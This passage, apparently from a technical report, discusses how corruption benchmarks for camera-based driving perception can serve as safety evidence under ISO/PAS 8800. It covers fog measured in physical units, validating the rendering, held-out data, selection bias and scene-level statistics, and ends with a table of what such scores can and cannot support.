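*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* gives an example of a requirement under ISO/PAS 8800 for a component that detects whether a car is inside the area where hands-off driving is allowed. The component's accuracy must fall by less than 1 per cent when satellite positions are off by 5 metres, when camera images are blurred or noisy, or in "light-moderate" rain or fog. A corruption benchmark is an obvious way to test the blur and noise. An engineer would have to define "light-moderate" in millimetres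 per hour and metres of visibility before testing the weather conditions.

In the example, developers then estimate the vehicle's remaining risk from many test scenarios and compare it with a target, such as one undesired event per million kilometres. If the risk is too high, they tighten the component's requirements and test again.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already broken down the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for its components, but argues that nobody has done this for Level 3 systems. Without that breakdown, a developer can report that a detector kept 80 per cent of its performance in fog but can't show whether 80 per cent is enough.

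In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) propose writing the conditions into the performance requirement. For example, the detector must identify pedestrians at or near a crossing from 50 metres away under a specified set of camera conditions. A detection rate measured at 50 metres with a given amount of dirt on the lens could show whether a detector meets such a requirement, but a general "robustness" score would not.

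One paper lists camera problems in five groups, including wear, use and environment, and combines the possible states within each group. This gives grids of 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 situations, or 252 in total. Combining all five groups with one another would give about 80 million. The method still needs a way to choose the combinations that matter, which the paper leaves to future work. States such as "low" and "high" obstruction also need measurable boundaries.

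The UN rules largely let manufacturers choose their metrics, so a developer could include a corruption score in a safety case and explain its relevance. It is unclear how much weight an approval authority would give the score.

### Making a score worth more

Five changes would make a benchmark result much more useful to a developer who wants evidence for the earlier ODD limit, which allows 80 km/h in fog with an MOR of at least 100 metres.

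1. Use measured units. The developer generates fog with β = 0.03 per metre, which matches the limit, and slightly thinner and thicker fog at 0.025 and 0.035 (MORs of about 120 and 86 metres).
2. Check the rendering. As with a simulator, engineers compare how often the detector finds a dark car 80 metres away in natural fog and in artificial fog of the same density. Data from a fog chamber can help at short range. One real dataset used in *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* includes 1,500 chamber samples.
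3. Replace AP with a measure linked to danger, such as the share of stopped cars in the lane that the detector finds before they are 80 metres away. The longest run of missed frames belongs beside it.
4. Connect the result to the vehicle. Engineers feed the measured errors into a simulator that includes tracking, the other sensors and braking, then check a sample of the outcomes on a foggy track.
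5. Keep some test data untouched, including the scenes and the settings of the artificial fog.

Michaelis and colleagues built a version of the last rule into their benchmark. Developers should not train on any of the 15 test corruptions, but they can use four others during development. This conflicts with good engineering, because training on artificial fog can make a detector safer. When Sakaridis and colleagues trained a model on artificial fog, its segmentation score on 101 real foggy images rose from 34.9 to 37.8 per cent. Developers should be free to do the same, but they then have to test with real fog, or with different scenes and a different method of making fog.

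Repeated testing on the same data can inflate the reported score, even if the team never trains on that data. Suppose a team tests 20 equally good versions of a detector, and chance varies each score with a standard deviation of about one point. The best of the 20 will score nearly two points above its true level on average. If the team submits only that version and its score, the assessor will see an improvement that does not exist. A final run on fresh data removes this bias.

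Images of the same scene, like track runs on the same night, are not independent. If a detector had no late detections in 37,500 corrupted images, made from 500 scenes in 75 versions each, the zero-event formula would put its failure rate below 0.008 per cent at 95 per cent confidence when counting every image, but below 0.6 per cent when counting each scene once. Aher's 600 corrupted clips have the same problem because they come from ten scenes. Aher balanced the development and test halves by scene, so clips of the same streets appear in both, and a monitor tuned on one half could do well on the other partly for that reason.

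### Uses and limits

| Use | What a score can support | What must accompany it |
|---|---|---|
| Screening for triggering conditions | A decision to investigate a condition further | Sensor analysis, and real tests that include conditions missing from the benchmark |
| Choosing between detectors | A provisional ranking where artificial and real results agree, as they did for snow | A comparison of the leading candidates in real weather |
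| Regression test after an update | A warning that the new version is worse on the same images | Separate results for each corruption and for clear weather, plus fresh test scenes |
| Testing an exit monitor | Whether its output changes as the image gets worse | Measured weather, and a record of when the car's own detector failed |
| Component evidence under ISO/PAS 8800 | That the component meets a stated requirement in the rendered conditions | Physical units, validated rendering, and a requirement derived from the vehicle's acceptable risk |
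| Claim about the vehicle's safety in bad weather | Very little by itself | Exposure data, tests of the whole vehicle in real weather, and monitoring in use |
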